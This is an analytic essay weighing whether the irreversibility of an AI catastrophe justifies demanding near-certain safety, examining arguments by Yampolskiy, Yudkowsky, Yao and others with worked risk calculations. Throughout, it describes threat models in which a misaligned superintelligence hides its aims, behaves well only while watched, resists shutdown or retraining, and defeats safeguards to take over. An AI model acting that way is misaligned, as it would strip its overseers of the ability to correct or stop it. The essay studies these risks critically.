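# Irreversible catastrophe and the demand for near-certain AI safety

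## The argument from irreversible failure and its terms

The argument from irreversible failure concerns how safe an artificial intelligence must be before anyone builds it. It contrasts failures that people can learn from and correct with failures that they can't. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause, manufacturers change the part or the procedure, and later passengers fly a little more safely. People learned much of what they know about managing danger this way. A failure that killed everyone, or left the survivors permanently unable to change their situation, would leave nobody able to investigate it and use the findings.

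Much of the vocabulary for this contrast comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom calls a disaster endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it annihilates them or cripples them permanently. Death is terminal for a person, and genocide is terminal for a people. He reserves the term "existential risk" for risks that are terminal for humankind as a whole, and concludes that we cannot manage them by trial and error. Even a world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same distinction for AI. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential.

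An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover and steer its own future. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all intellectual work. Control means keeping an AI's behaviour within limits that humans set. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) describes two broad methods. Capability control restricts what a system can do, through isolation, off switches and tripwires. Motivational control shapes the system's aims so that it would avoid harm even without restrictions. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restrictions are at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence, so safety depends mostly on its aims.

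### The argument in steps

1. Losing control of a superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody can undo an existential catastrophe.
3. When nobody can undo a harm, any appreciable chance of it is unacceptable.
4. So nobody should build a superintelligence unless control of it is near-certain.
5. Near-certainty is unavailable.
6. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy's position is close to this one. The better-known case against superintelligence, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a different structure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reconstruct it as four claims, all of which must hold: current techniques can reach superintelligence; the resulting systems will not have aims compatible with human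 survival; such a system would overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure would be final. Anyone who accepts all four expects catastrophe, and so needs no special rule about small chances to refuse to build such a system. The six-step argument is meant to persuade people who think catastrophe is merely possible, and for them it depends almost entirely on step three.

Barrett and colleagues also point to a gap in the book that resembles the gap between steps two and three. Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate international treaty against superintelligence. Their case for it also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must act now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these claims far less fully than for the danger itself.

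### When a loss is permanent

The phrase "loss of control" can obscure much of what steps one and two are supposed to establish. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared existing definitions and found that they disagree about whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues therefore separate "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain, perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and of the greatest severity, as in extinction. Only the strict kind belongs in step one. A writer who includes permanence in the definition does not have to argue separately for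 step two, but does have to show that an AI system could cause such an extreme outcome.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to keep these questions apart. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never rebuild, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future, which could happen to a population that is healthy and rich. Let C stand for a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E for any of the three existential outcomes, and Q for the probability that humanity avoids all three given that C has happened. Then

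P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The factor 1 − Q is the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, is unrecoverable. The last term covers existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe. For example, people might hand decisions to automated systems one by one until they had no way to take back control.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 2 percent, that humanity would avoid all three outcomes in 95 percent of such catastrophes, and that the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe is 0.2 percent. The catastrophe route then contributes 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent, and the total existential risk is 0.3 percent. If humanity would avoid the three outcomes in only half of such catastrophes, the total is 1.2 percent, four times as high, even though catastrophe is no more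 likely. Anyone who argues directly from "AI could cause a catastrophe" to "AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo" is tacitly setting Q at zero.

But Q alone is a poor measure of safety. If a new safeguard prevented half of the catastrophes in the first version of the example, and all the prevented ones were recoverable, Q would drop from 95 to 90 percent while the existential risk stayed the same.

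Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanent loss needs its own evidence explaining why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Showing that the loss would be severe or long-lasting is not enough, because a society that has not recovered by a certain date might still recover later. Extinction is permanent by its nature, but it is hard to reach. People live scattered across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor.

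Environmental science has had similar trouble with the word. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that substantively used "irreversible" or "reversible" and found that about three-quarters never defined the term. Some authors used "irreversible" categorically, for changes that can never be reversed, such as the extinction of a species. Others meant that a change would not reverse on a human timescale, though it might over thousands of years. Human extinction is irreversible in the categorical sense. AI rule that lasted five centuries and then collapsed would be irreversible for everyone who lived under it. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what people could still make of the future afterwards.

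Recovery from a failure involving superintelligence might be impossible because the system itself would prevent it. In the reconstruction by Barrett and colleagues, a superintelligence with the wrong aims gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower humanity if it tried, and conceals those aims until humans have lost control. Unlike a melted-down reactor, an AI might resist a clean-up that threatened its goal. This makes permanent failure more plausible for superintelligence than for most technologies, but only if a single system, or several acting together, can get that far ahead of everyone else.

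Much of the public dispute is about that condition. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast and find where opposing arguments diverge. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a wide population of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Across the podcast's arguments about existential risk, most of the basic disagreements were likewise about causes (about 40 percent) or forecasts (26 percent), while 11 percent were about values.

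The comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy does not show that everybody already accepts step three, because two people can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of it is also unacceptable.

### Why finality does not settle how much risk is acceptable

The argument moves from an outcome in step two to a chance of that outcome in step three. Death is irreversible, yet people drive to work knowing that each trip carries some small chance of it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forward. An afternoon spent on tennis, for example, never comes back. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a narrower class of losses, after which nothing can restore the earlier state, or nothing can restore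 it adequately. The 2008 paper observes that people put a price on the risk of even these losses. When the size and likelihood of a harm are uncertain, irreversibility gives a reason to pay extra to keep one's options open, which is weaker than a prohibition.

Suppose that a project would bring a benefit B, and that with probability p it would cause a loss L. Someone who weighs only expected gains against expected losses will accept the project when p × L is smaller than B, or when p is smaller than B divided by L. Finality makes L very large, because the loss takes in everything that would otherwise have come later, including the welfare of future generations. The highest acceptable probability might then be one in a billion or lower, but it is still above zero for any finite L.

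To get from there to step three, a defender needs another premise. One option is that the loss is infinitely bad, so no benefit could offset any chance of it. But if refusing to build also leaves some chance of extinction from another cause, both options carry an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses can't show which option is better. Another is that some goods cannot be traded off at all. Sunstein discusses the related idea that certain losses are different in kind from others, but distinguishes it from infinite value and says that no particular policy follows from it. A defender might appeal instead to consent. Drivers mostly choose the risks they run, while a company that builds a superintelligence would impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. That is a serious objection, and it would have considerable force even if the harm were reversible.

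Step three also depends on what "appreciable" means. If it means "too large to accept", the step is true by definition but uninformative. For the step to be informative, "appreciable" has to specify a level, and we can't derive that level from any fact about irreversibility.

### What "near-certain" can mean

Steps four and five both refer to near-certainty, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the probability of existential catastrophe is zero (complete safety), that the probability is below some stated limit, say one in a million, or that there is high confidence that the probability is below that limit. An estimate can easily meet the second standard without meeting the third. An engineer's best estimate might be one in ten million, which is under the limit, but the evidence for it might be so thin that the engineer would not be surprised if the true figure were a thousand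 times higher.

The argument works only if the phrase means the same thing throughout. If it means zero probability, step five is easy to defend, since hardly any complex system comes with that guarantee, but step four then sets a standard that hardly any technology has met. If it means a probability below a limit, step four becomes much more reasonable, but step five becomes a factual claim that needs support. The argument fails if a defender uses the strict meaning to show that near-certainty is unavailable and the looser one to show that it is a fair requirement.

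High confidence concerns whether a system has been shown to be safe, which is different from whether it is safe. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because decisions have to rest on what people know at the time, and at the time they could not rule out ignition. A superintelligence could likewise be harmless without anyone being able to know this in advance, so a person can accept step five without believing that the machine would do any damage.

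Engineers in hazardous industries present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case can stop reflecting what anyone understands, because teams work under time pressure and AI tools can now write text that looks coherent whether or not a person understands it. They tested their proposed remedy on an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI system write its product code. The company's safety case contained a figure of 1 in 10,000. A list of things the decision-maker did not understand included how that figure was derived, which was marked as understood "not at all", with a note that the decision depended on it.

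Any probability of failure also needs a unit, because the chance per action, the chance per year and the total chance over the whole life of a technology can differ enormously. If each year carries an independent risk p, the total over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in ten thousand per year, the total is about 1 percent over a century and nearly 10 percent over a thousand years. At one in a billion per action, a system that takes a million actions a day would accumulate a chance of about 31 percent in a single year. In one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yampolskiy clearly has the total in mind, since he compares permanent AI safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

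Risks do not always build up like this. If the danger lies in aims that a system acquired once, during training, then its millionth action is not a new, independent risk. The aims were either dangerous from the start or not, so most of the risk arrives at a single moment.

### Five views of how safe is safe enough

People who take the possibility of a final failure seriously hold five main views on how much safety to require. Yampolskiy accepts only complete safety, and since he thinks it unattainable, he considers no superintelligence safe enough. Others focus on the first critical try, the first time AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and demand exceptional confidence beforehand because nobody could learn from a failure. Some would set a risk limit, a maximum probability of catastrophe per year or in total, and forbid any system that exceeds it. Advocates of precaution want protective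 action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely, and some add a rule against ruin, a loss so complete that no later gain can make up for it. People who look to aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable, given what it would cost to reduce it further.

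## The case for accepting only complete safety

Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, came to the demand for complete safety by comparing AI with computer security in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). (The second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) The damage from a break-in to an ordinary computer system is usually tolerable. Someone loses money or privacy, occasionally a life, and the engineers get another chance, so they aim to reduce the number of successful attacks. With a superintelligence there might be no other chance, so the aim has to be that no attack on the safeguards ever succeeds. A security breach is also usually partial, since a thief may copy only some of the files, whereas Yampolskiy and Spellchecker hold that people either control a superintelligence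 or do not.

They then argue that nobody can meet this aim. Under what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, every security system eventually fails, and anyone who knows of one that hasn't should "just wait longer". As evidence, they note that people have picked locks, emptied bank vaults, counterfeited money and escaped from the most secure prisons. They similarly conclude from a list of AI failures between 1959 and 2016 that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.

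Calling this a theorem overstates it. It generalizes from things that failed, and no observation could count against it, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the failure has not happened yet. Many safeguards also go out of use before they fail. A bridge could have some chance of collapsing every day for eighty years and still be standing when engineers take it down.

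Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also compare AI with people. Thousands of years of law, religion, education and punishment have not produced a person who is certain to be safe, and the best we can hope for is to keep dangerous tendencies at a level that society can survive. In an interview recorded in September for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy explained why society's survival so far doesn't reassure him about AI. Humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual, but this would not hold for a system vastly more intelligent than any of them. His case therefore depends on the gap in power as well as on the fallibility of safeguards.

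In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that the most we can hope for is safer AI, which is not safe enough when the existence of humanity is at stake. For such impacts, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He concentrates on the worst case, as cryptographers do, because anyone who can handle the hardest version of a problem can handle the easier ones. Here the hardest version is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, since a person can check all of its code. He also puts the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled, because computer scientists normally ask whether a problem is solvable before they invest in it, and nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable.

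The same paper quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the much weaker "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is aiming for proof.

Even if control is all or nothing, the chance of keeping it comes in degrees. A parachute either opens in time or it doesn't, but any parachutist would prefer one that fails once in a hundred thousand jumps to one that fails once in a hundred. The claim that there is no partial safety is plausible about outcomes but false about probabilities, which a standard for what people may build has to take into account.

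### The perpetual safety machine

In later interviews, Yampolskiy's argument is mainly about time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he said that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. In his view, developers might do a good job with the next few models and keep up for a while, but not indefinitely, because defenders have to cover an unlimited number of weak points and an attacker needs only one.

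The 2024 interview is one of those that Koçak and colleagues analysed. In a check of 200 chains of reasoning that their language models had extracted, two human reviewers accepted 196 without reservation. The premises that the models found for Yampolskiy are, in substance:

- A perpetual motion machine is impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence is analogous to one.
- Permanent safety would take software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and nobody has ever managed that with complex software. (Yampolskiy left the second half unstated, and the models supplied it.)
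- AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malicious people.
- An existential failure allows no second chance.
- Mathematical checking of software can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code where no one is checking.

The conclusion is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but this does not make failure likely. Nobody can guarantee that a particular bridge will stand until next year either, and most bridges will. To show that safety will fail, Yampolskiy needs a reason to think that a substantial chance of failure will keep recurring.

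Requiring that an AI system have no bugs is also stricter than requiring that humanity survive it. Fridman pointed out to Yampolskiy that it is a big leap from making a system do something unintended to making it do something that destroys civilization. Yampolskiy replied that damage is proportionate to capability, and that when present systems fail, the damage is limited because they can't do more. This is a good reason to expect worse failures from more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that every failure of a powerful system will be as bad as that system could make it.

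The analogy with perpetual motion has a similar weakness. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because energy is conserved and every real machine loses some of it. No known law sets a minimum yearly chance of losing control of an AI. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, LeCun's rival analogy is the turbojet. Engineers began without a general theory of turbojet safety and refined the designs over decades, and the better engines were also safer. Koçak and colleagues trace the choice between these analogies to the two men's disagreement about how gradually AI will advance.

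Yampolskiy often puts the chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity above 99 percent. In the 2026 interview he explained that he uses the number to mean that control is impossible, and that the individual nines do not measure anything. He compared the question to asking for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which he would put at zero. In an undated interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host mentioned 99.99 percent and he answered "Keep adding nines", but he gave two reasons for stopping short of 100. People might decide to build only specialized tools, or his argument might contain a mistake. At 99.99 percent, those two possibilities together would have a chance of at most one in ten thousand. That is very little to allow for error in a long argument about machines that nobody has built, especially from someone who holds that all complex software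 has bugs.

### How risk adds up over time

The most persuasive part of the case is that yearly risks build up. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is about 90 percent over a century but only 37 percent over a thousand years. Given enough time, any constant risk above zero, however small, brings the chance of survival arbitrarily close to zero.

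But the risk might not be constant. The probability that a failure occurs in a given year, provided that it has not occurred before, is called the hazard rate. If the hazard rates in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. Every year carries some risk, but the yearly risks add up to only 2 percent. The chance of at least one failure can't be larger than this sum, so the chance of surviving for ever is at least 98 percent (it is 98.01 percent). In general, as long as no single year brings certain failure, lasting survival has a positive probability exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. For that probability to be high, the total has to be small.

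The table gives the chance of survival under several patterns. All the figures are illustrative.

| Yearly risk | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, growing by 5% of itself each year | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0% |
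| 1%, halving each year until it reaches 0.01%, then constant | 97% | 89% | 0% |
| 1%, halving each year without end | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the fourth row, the risk falls every year, but too slowly for the sum of the yearly risks to be finite, so failure is eventually certain. But the chance of failure does not reach 50 percent for about 10³⁰ years, by which time the stars will have burned out. We may therefore learn nothing about any period that matters to anyone from a proof that a system must eventually fail.

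Yampolskiy's argument needs something like friction, a floor below which the yearly risk can't fall. He gives reasons to expect one: developers will keep building more capable systems, which creates new chances for things to go wrong each year, malicious people will keep trying to misuse them, and hardware will keep breaking. If the gap between human and machine ability keeps widening, the risk might even grow, as in the first row. But people might also find and repair faults faster than they introduce them, stop building new systems once they have one that works, or use trustworthy AI to guard against the rest. Which pattern is right is an empirical question. We can't settle it from the fact that every system is fallible, because every system in the table is fallible in every year.

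A falling hazard rate isn't necessarily good news either. Suppose a system is equally likely to have sound aims, which pose no risk, or flawed aims, which carry a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The overall risk in the first year is 0.5 percent. If humanity survives a century, the probability that the aims are sound rises to about 73 percent and the risk for the following year falls to about 0.27 percent, though nobody has made the system safer. The chance of surviving for ever, judged from the start, is 50 percent. The hazard rate falls towards zero, as lasting survival requires, but the gamble is still appalling because the yearly risks start too high and fall too slowly.

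### One error in a billion decisions

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that society will demand an error rate of one in a billion or lower from very powerful AI, and that nobody could achieve or verify such a rate. He starts from the risk-management principle that the more people an accident could kill, the less often society will tolerate it. Yao reasons that as AI becomes more capable without limit, the damage it could do also grows without limit, so the error rate that society will accept approaches zero.

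Under Yao's own formula, the acceptable rate approaches zero as the loss grows but stays positive for any finite loss. The loss of life from an accident is finite because it cannot exceed the world's population.

Yao then calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error per billion decisions, would produce a "catastrophic failure" about every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 a year.

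The division is correct, but everything depends on the word "catastrophic". Earlier in the paper Yao defines an unsafe output as one that does any harm at all, and a catastrophe as harm above some critical threshold. The error rate measures how often outputs are unsafe, so it covers trivial mistakes, such as booking somebody on the wrong train, as well as terrible ones. The number of catastrophes is

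decisions per year × error rate × share of errors that are catastrophic

and Yao in effect sets the last term at one. If one error in a million were catastrophic, the same system would cause a catastrophe about once in 32,000 years, which comes to a chance of roughly 0.3 percent per century. Nobody knows the true share, and one in a million is only an example, but the result is proportional to it.

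The 31 catastrophes a year in this calculation also could not be existential, because humanity can go extinct only once. People would have to survive them, and somebody would presumably try to switch the system off after the second or third.

Yao offers a reply of sorts when discussing why the worst case matters more than the average. A highly capable system with the wrong aims would search for situations in which the safeguards fail, rather than make errors at random, so its rare errors might well be the disastrous ones. This is a serious point, but it removes the basis for the figure of 11.6 days, which treats errors as accidents that occur at a steady rate. A system waiting for its opportunity might make no harmful decision for years and then make one. An average error rate would be of very little use in predicting when, or whether, that would happen.

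The calculation also doesn't support the one-in-a-billion requirement that Yao claims to derive from it. If every error were a catastrophe, keeping catastrophes to one in 10,000 years at that speed would require an error rate of about three in a quadrillion, far below one in a billion. Despite Yao's talk of impossibility, the paper closes with three options rather than accepting only complete safety: limit AI to what people can verify, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or invent a different approach to safety.

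### Whether imperfect safety makes the failure worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that adding safeguards might even do harm if every safeguard is bound to fail in the end. They offer it as a philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so that she dies when she might have broken a few bones. Anyone who is sure that she will fall should refuse. The version for AI has four premises:

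1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures for AI. The argument does not apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not later become more dangerous.

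This is awkward for Yampolskiy, who accepts something close to the first premise. In the 2026 interview he said that today's precautions make AI safer but not safe, and that they gain time. If developers use that time to build more powerful systems, Cappelen and colleagues' reasoning implies that the precautions do harm by providing it.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that safety can't stay ahead of danger. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Second, near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, while destruction takes hardly any. Third, if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, chance fluctuations will eventually put harm ahead. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where a single lapse by Superman is enough for disaster even if he is ahead most of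 the time.

The upper limit on reliability comes closest to the minimum that the mathematics requires. But a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Three safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time will all fail together only once in a million if their failures are independent. Independence is hard to achieve with a superintelligence, which might find one trick that defeats all three.

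The argument from fluctuations works only if the two sides stay evenly matched. A gambler who starts with ten dollars and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin, against an opponent with unlimited money, is certain to go broke eventually. But if she wins 60 percent of the tosses, the chance that she ever goes broke is under 2 percent. Her luck still fluctuates, but her winnings tend to grow until no likely run of losses could wipe them out. Whether safety would have a similar advantage is an empirical question.

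Cappelen and colleagues also define "failure" broadly, in a footnote, as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It is quite believable that AI will cause at least one such event over the coming centuries, but an existential catastrophe could still be unlikely. They reject the claim that an existential catastrophe is certain because, they say, a superintelligence might ignore us much as we ignore ants.

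Dropping the assumption that failure is certain weakens the argument for accepting only complete safety less than one might expect. Suppose that an early failure does 1 unit of damage and ends the danger, while a late failure does 100. Without a safety measure, the early failure is sure to happen. The measure prevents it but leaves a 10 percent chance of the late failure. The expected damage is 1 unit without the measure and 10 units with it, so the measure is a bad idea even though it works nine times out of ten.

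The assumption that the early failure ends the danger is questionable. The climber may go home with her broken ankle, but AI developers may repair the damage and carry on. Let q be the chance that the safety measure prevents the late failure, and let r be the chance that an early failure would lead people to prevent the late one, by frightening or teaching them. The expected damage is 100 × (1 − q) with the measure and 1 + 100 × (1 − r) without it, so the measure is worth having if q is greater than r − 0.01. Roughly, the measure should be at least as likely to prevent the late failure as an early failure would be. If q is 90 percent and r is 50 percent, the expected damage is 10 units with the measure and 51 without.

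Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning from failure. Their main reply is that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, so looking at a series of climbs changes nothing. That would be right if the climbs were separate, but not if one fall changes how people make the next climb, or whether they make it. They also consider the possibility that a severe failure would end all climbing while a mild one would not. They call this somewhat naive, but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

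They make two further concessions that narrow the conclusion. First, if there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. Beyond that height, a later fall is no worse, and delaying it gives people more years of life. Second, they accept that measures that make a failure both less likely and less severe could be a great idea, like handles fixed to the rock face that the climber can grab as she falls. This leaves a reasonable warning about one kind of safeguard, which hides a fault in a weak system until the fault appears in a strong one.

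### What remains of the demand for zero risk

In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on general AI. Computing hardware was getting cheaper, and they thought the first such system might be built in somebody's garage. By 2026 Yampolskiy was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with the United States and China putting pressure on the leading companies. He told an interviewer that "not doing things is very easy." He argues that society could get the benefits from systems that do a single job, such as predicting how proteins fold.

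One person can easily refrain from building a superintelligence, but a permanent ban succeeds only if everyone able to build one refrains forever. If the chance that somebody evades the ban is 1 percent a year, the chance that somebody does so within a century is 63 percent. A ban, like the safety controls on a superintelligence, would have to work forever without failing. Anyone who accepts only complete safety would therefore have to reject a ban along with every other option, so that standard can't help anyone choose between them.

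An imperfect ban might still be by far the best choice. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yampolskiy believes, even a ban that held for only fifty years would be worth a great deal. But this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the ban would reduce that likelihood, so it doesn't require a rule against small risks.

Two parts of his position still hold. One is that he is right to distrust average performance, because a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence about a system that might look for the exact conditions in which its safeguards fail.

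The other argument concerns permanence. Yampolskiy is right that making AI safer is not enough if it means accepting a small risk that stays the same every year. Even a risk of one in a million per year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years. People who care about a future that long need the yearly risk to keep falling fast enough that the total stays small.

This condition is weaker than requiring zero risk, but it is still demanding. Suppose people accepted a total risk of 1 percent over all future time. If each new generation of AI added a risk of 0.1 percent, ten generations would reach that limit, and the eleventh would exceed it even if it were no more dangerous than the others. Each generation would have to be sufficiently safer than the last, even though it would also be more powerful. The early systems matter most. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and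 halves every year, half of the total risk falls in the first year, before anyone can learn from experience.

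## One attempt at superintelligence, and what can be learned before it

Yampolskiy doubts that people could control a superintelligence for ever, while Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that they would survive the first one. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of obstacles to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is, roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

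Yudkowsky argues that somebody will eventually run an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. It might be able to design molecular machinery, or to break into other computers and build something smarter than itself there. Alignment, which means giving an AI aims compatible with what people want, has to succeed on that first critical try. He accepts that weaker systems will provide all sorts of information beforehand, but he attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. He thinks that if everyone could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed the world, people would work out within a century which of their ideas were sound.

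Being able to retry greatly reduces how reliable each attempt must be. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 44 independent attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. Someone with only one attempt who wants the same assurance has to raise its chance of success from 10 percent to 99 percent by preparation alone.

*AGI Ruin* combines the single attempt with a deadline. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. A careful developer therefore couldn't stop at a weak, harmless system. It would need an AI powerful enough to prevent the others from building a dangerous one, and an AI that powerful would itself be dangerous. He thinks that having only one attempt would be a terrifying challenge by historical standards even with unlimited time, as would meeting a deadline even with unlimited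 attempts.

### Why safe tests differ from the real conditions

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into two periods. "Before" is the period in which no AI can kill everyone, and "After" is the period in which one AI, or several together, could. Researchers can run as many experiments as they like Before, but the results have to hold After, when a failed experiment would kill everyone.

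They compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse absolute power, so it tries him out as the mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave perfectly there because the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, an option he never had in the town. The trial is safe only because Bob lacks real power, which also makes it a poor test.

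*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses space probes to illustrate the problem with artificial superintelligence (ASI). NASA's $813 million Mars Observer lost contact 330 days into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours, which collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well, but no centrifuge or vacuum chamber on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

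His other example, the Viking 1 probe, could accept new software by radio, which gave engineers a way to fix unforeseen mistakes. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to improve how it managed its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including any that might have fixed the problem, and the engineers never regained contact.

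Developers who plan to retrain an AI or switch it off if something goes wrong rely on a similar channel. A probe loses its channel by accident, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could deliberately close the one its developers rely on. A system is usually more likely to reach its goal, whatever that goal is, if it stays switched on and nobody changes the goal.

The comparison with space probes understates one difficulty of testing AI. NASA could have spent another $813 million to launch a duplicate of Mars Observer and watch it explode. Nobody can run an equivalent test on an AI that might kill everyone, because the test would have to reproduce that danger.

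In another respect the comparison is too harsh. Yudkowsky chose both missions because they failed, so they show how projects with a single attempt go wrong but not how often. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for never mentioning the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. Yudkowsky himself says in the 2026 post that space probes built by careful engineers succeed more often than not.

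A former aerospace engineer who commented on the post gave rough failure rates for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from off-the-shelf parts. Until about 2009, around half never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 percent. The commenter attributed most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to parts that had already flown on other people's satellites, which means many of the later launches were not really first tries.

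*AGI Ruin* gives reasons to expect a larger gap between testing and use for AI than for a probe. Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it, which they can't do with outputs that kill them. They have to train the model at a safe level of ability and hope that its good behaviour carries over to a dangerous one. More capable systems also have options that weaker ones lacked, and some problems may appear only then. Researchers could try to provoke those problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee and reproduce every lethal problem, and that their solutions would still have to work on the dangerous system.

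Researchers might instead trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that people can still fool with imaginary weapons is in a different situation from a superintelligence that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers might also study an AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with real power. That prediction would depend on a theory of how those workings change as the AI becomes more capable, and nobody can fully test such a theory before an AI has that power.

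### How much safety the argument asks for

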